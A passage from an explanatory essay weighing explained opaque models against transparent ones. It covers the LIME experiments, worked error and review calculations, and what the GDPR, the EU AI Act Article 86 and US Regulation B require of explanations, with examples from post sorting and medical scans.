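"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested two such uses on the newsgroup classifier described earlier. That classifier was 94.0 percent accurate on its own test set but only 57.3 percent accurate on websites about Christianity and atheism. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6 percent on the test set and 69.0 percent on the websites. Anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. Most people recruited online picked the better one after seeing explanations of how each classified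 a few messages.

In the other experiment, people with no training in machine learning read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice with new people. Each person needed about 3.6 minutes per round, and the final classifiers did much better on the websites. No group removed words without seeing explanations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from LIME.

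This is still the best-supported use, because the classifier's accuracy on new data showed that the changes had worked. It also suits text particularly well, since anyone can recognize an irrelevant word such as "Posting".

Explanations have also exposed shortcuts in medical models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may well have been accurate in that hospital, but it could fail if the pattern of visits changed. A developer who finds this can remove the variable and retrain the model, but a doctor who sees it in one patient's explanation still has to decide how ill the patient is.

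## When is an explained opaque model enough, and when is a transparent one needed?

When choosing between the two, it helps to ask questions in a certain order, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if a transparent model is just as accurate on the data at hand, there is no need to check whether heat maps explain the opaque model faithfully.

### The order of checks

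A team should first measure the accuracy gap on its own data, developing both models with the same care. Published gaps range from nothing to about a dozen points, so they are a poor guide to a new task. Crook and colleagues complain that Rudin allows for long work on the features of a transparent model but never asks what the same effort could achieve in explaining an opaque one. They treat development time as a third quantity in the trade-off, alongside performance and explainability. With more time, a team may be able to avoid having to trade one of these for the other.

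The team should also test the transparent model with only as many terms as people will read. If a concept bottleneck needs hundreds of terms to reach its best score, it is not transparent to someone who reads only ten of them.

Small test sets can mislead about the accuracy gap between two models. Suppose that on 30 of 500 test cases exactly one of the two models is right, and that the opaque model wins 20 of those 30. The gap is two percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 5,000 cases and a split of 200 to 100, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If a large test shows no gap that matters, the transparent model is the better choice.

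If there is a real gap, the choice depends on who will use the explanations and for which question. A developer looking for shortcuts can work with attributions, because each one is only a lead to follow up. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation can be better than a complete one for this purpose, since the volume of a complete one may hide the fault. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, which calls for a counterfactual. Reviewers who must accept or reject single predictions have gained little from explanations in most experiments, so a team planning to use explanations this way should test them with its own reviewers first. A judge who has to confirm that a risk score followed a permitted procedure needs a transparent model, because heat maps and counterfactuals don't contain the steps of that procedure.

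A local explanation that suits the question still has to be true of the model in use. Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, because the team can run the model on the changed input. For an attribution, the team should write down what readers will conclude from it, such as "the model relied on these words", and test that conclusion by altering a few hundred inputs. Crook and colleagues warn that a heat map can be faithful and still omit weaker influences. That matters if one of them is race or sex, and varying that attribute directly is the safer test.

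These tests need to be repeated whenever the model changes, because an explanation method that passed on the old version may fail on the new one. Valdes Gonzalez points out that customers don't control when the provider of a hosted language model updates it. Such services also often return only a label, or scores that can't be compared between versions, which limits the choice of explanation method. A fine-tuned model on the company's own computers is just as opaque, but it stays the same until the company changes it.

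The last check compares the harm from extra errors with the harm from errors nobody can detect. An audit of 1,000 random cases measures the accuracy of a 95 percent accurate model to within about 1.4 points. Suppose the model starts to fail on every case from a small hospital that supplies 1 percent of cases. The audit will include about ten of them, and overall accuracy will fall by only about one point, which is within the audit's margin of error. In a transparent model, an odd weight on something specific to that hospital might have revealed the problem before anyone used the model.

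Some hidden errors are easy to find without a transparent model. Haiku, for example, tended to rate credit applicants as bad risks, recognizing 80 to 84 percent of the bad risks but only 14 to 26 percent of the good ones. Butler and colleagues credit their readable features with exposing this tendency, but anyone with the labels and predictions can compute those rates. A transparent model is more valuable for finding failures that nobody has thought to check for.

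### An example with 100,000 cases

Suppose an opaque model is 95 percent accurate and a transparent one is 93 percent accurate. On 100,000 cases, the opaque model makes 5,000 errors and the transparent one makes 7,000. If reviewers who see local explanations of the opaque model correct 10 percent of its errors, 4,500 remain. To match that, reviewers of the transparent model must correct 2,500 of its errors, or about 36 percent.

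In general, let $E_o$ and $E_t$ be the numbers of errors the opaque and transparent models make, and $c_o$ and $c_t$ the shares that reviewers correct. The transparent model does at least as well if

$$c_t \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{E_o\,(1-c_o)}{E_t}.$$

The required share depends heavily on the gap:

| Accuracy of transparent model (%) | Gap (points) | Errors | Share reviewers must correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
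| 94.5 | 0.5 | 5,500 | 18 |
| 94 | 1 | 6,000 | 25 |
| 93 | 2 | 7,000 | 36 |
| 90 | 5 | 10,000 | 55 |
| 85 | 10 | 15,000 | 70 |

The best recent image designs belong near the top of this table, and word-count models of sentiment near the bottom. Even 36 percent is optimistic, given how little a transparent model's weights helped people in the hotel-review experiment.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never overturn a right answer. If they overturn 1 percent of the opaque model's 95,000 right answers, they add 950 errors while correcting 500. The total rises to 5,450, so the company would have had fewer errors without reviewers. Reviewers reduce errors only if they overturn fewer than one right answer in 190.

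If reviewers of the transparent model also overturn 1 percent of its right answers, they must still correct about the same share of its errors to match the other team, but both teams then end up with 5,450 errors. To beat the opaque model alone, the reviewers would have to correct 42 percent of the transparent model's errors.

The calculation also assumes that each error has a separate cause. If one bad rule causes 2,500 of the transparent model's errors, someone who finds and corrects it can remove them all without reviewing individual cases. Developers who find that an opaque model relies on a shortcut can do something similar by retraining it. For most organizations, correcting shared causes is more realistic than reviewing every case, because reading 100,000 explanations at 30 seconds each takes more than 800 hours.

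### What the law requires

Several laws oblige organizations to explain decisions, regardless of the accuracy gap between opaque and transparent models. The main EU and US laws do not require a transparent model, but they differ in what a person can ask for.

| Law | Decisions covered | Reasons in one case? | Description of the procedure? | Could a post hoc attribution satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
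| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated, with serious effects | Yes | Yes, in plain words | Probably not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Yes, the main elements | Only the AI system's role | In part |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit | Yes, the principal reasons | No | Yes, if it is faithful |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether one existed. The EU Court of Justice confirmed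 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

In that case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. This explanation was unfaithful because it contradicted the decision.

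The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The system's complexity does not excuse withholding one. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough. The Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

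That account is close to a counterfactual, which a company can produce for an opaque model. So a counterfactual for a neural network might satisfy the GDPR, while a transparent model's long, unexplained list of coefficients might not. Butler and colleagues write that regulators in finance and healthcare already accept coefficients as sufficient explanation, but that seems too optimistic for the EU after this judgment.

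Attributions are a weaker candidate than counterfactuals. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand both which data a company used and how it used them. Shapley values mainly show which data it used. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* interprets the duty more strictly, as arguably including how raw data become feature values and how the model turns those values into a score. On that view, a points table with a short description would be enough, but Shapley values for a neural network would not. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a surrogate that reproduces the score by a different procedure.

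The applicant can seldom check any of this, because she cannot run the model. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the applicant's value on each factor and a year's worth of other scores, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require that much disclosure, but a company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This at least gives someone outside the company a chance to test whether the explanation is faithful.

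Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by such a decision can ask for its main elements and the AI system's role in it. An attribution might supply some of those elements, but it can't show whether the person deciding followed the score automatically or weighed it against other considerations.

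The article applies only where no other EU law already grants the right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects its practical effect to be limited. But many explained opaque models are meant to advise a person, and the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions generally does not cover them. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should let people recognize violations such as biased data or missing human oversight. A list of feature scores would rarely reveal either problem.

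It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 to claim an explanation before December 2027. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date stayed the same. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which the amendment delays until 2 December 2027.

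The amended Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the classification rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this means a bank with an old, unchanged scoring model might never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders must give the specific principal reasons, and they usually give no more than four. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

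An attribution fits this rule well. For scorecards, the commentary lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. SHAP ranks the features of a linear model in the same way. With an opaque model, the lender has to show that the top-ranked factors drove the refusal, and different attribution methods may rank different factors highest. A scorecard avoids that problem, and on tables of credit data it is often nearly as accurate.

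French law on decisions by public bodies comes closer to requiring transparency. On request, the body must disclose the parameters, where appropriate their weights in the case of the person concerned, and the operations the system carried out. A scorecard contains all of this, but no attribution for a deep network shows the operations in a form a citizen could follow.

### Sorting posts and reading scans

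A company that sorts a million posts a day by topic can usually keep an opaque model. If a transparent model were 93 percent accurate instead of 95, it would misplace another 20,000 posts a day. Each mistake does little harm, and readers can report it. Nobody will read a million explanations, so only the developers are likely to need them. The same goes for sorting holiday photographs.

The most accurate opaque model may still be the wrong choice. Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned models of the BERT family were ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster than prompted language models. If a model based on word counts scores within a point or two of the opaque models on the company's own posts, its lower cost alone may justify choosing it.

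Removing posts has more serious consequences than sorting them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell the author why a post was removed, including which rule it broke and whether automated tools were used. An opaque model can help by highlighting the sentence at issue. The author and a moderator can then judge whether that sentence breaks the rule without knowing how the model found it.

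Medical scans are harder, because a mistake can cost a life and may not come to light for months. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have cancer, and the two models make these errors:

| Model | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Transparent | 60 | 6,940 | 7,000 |

If one missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, the opaque model's errors do as much harm as 14,900 false alarms and the transparent model's as much as 12,940. At these thresholds for raising an alarm, the transparent model does less harm despite being less accurate. A fair comparison would first set each model's threshold to minimize harm, because the hospital could also catch more cancers by lowering the opaque model's threshold.

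Crook and colleagues suggest that performance may deserve more weight in medicine and explainability more in the courts. Giving performance more weight seems right for reading scans, since heat maps have done little to improve clinicians' accuracy and every competitive image model contains a deep network. EU law does not change this conclusion. A doctor normally makes the final decision, which takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Scan-reading software generally counts as a medical device, which the AI Act regulates separately from the Annex III uses that Article 86 covers. Such devices must meet the Act's high-risk requirements by 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

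The choice depends largely on whether the doctor can check the answer. If a network marks a fracture, a radiologist can look at the spot and confirm the break without knowing how the network found it, though the mark doesn't help with fractures the network missed. But nothing in the image can confirm a prediction that the patient will die within a year. For that kind of prediction, a hospital could use an opaque network only to measure things a radiologist can verify, such as the size of a tumour, and then use a short points table to calculate the risk from those measurements. If the table predicts deaths less accurately than a network that goes straight from scan to risk, the hospital has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a number its doctors can check.
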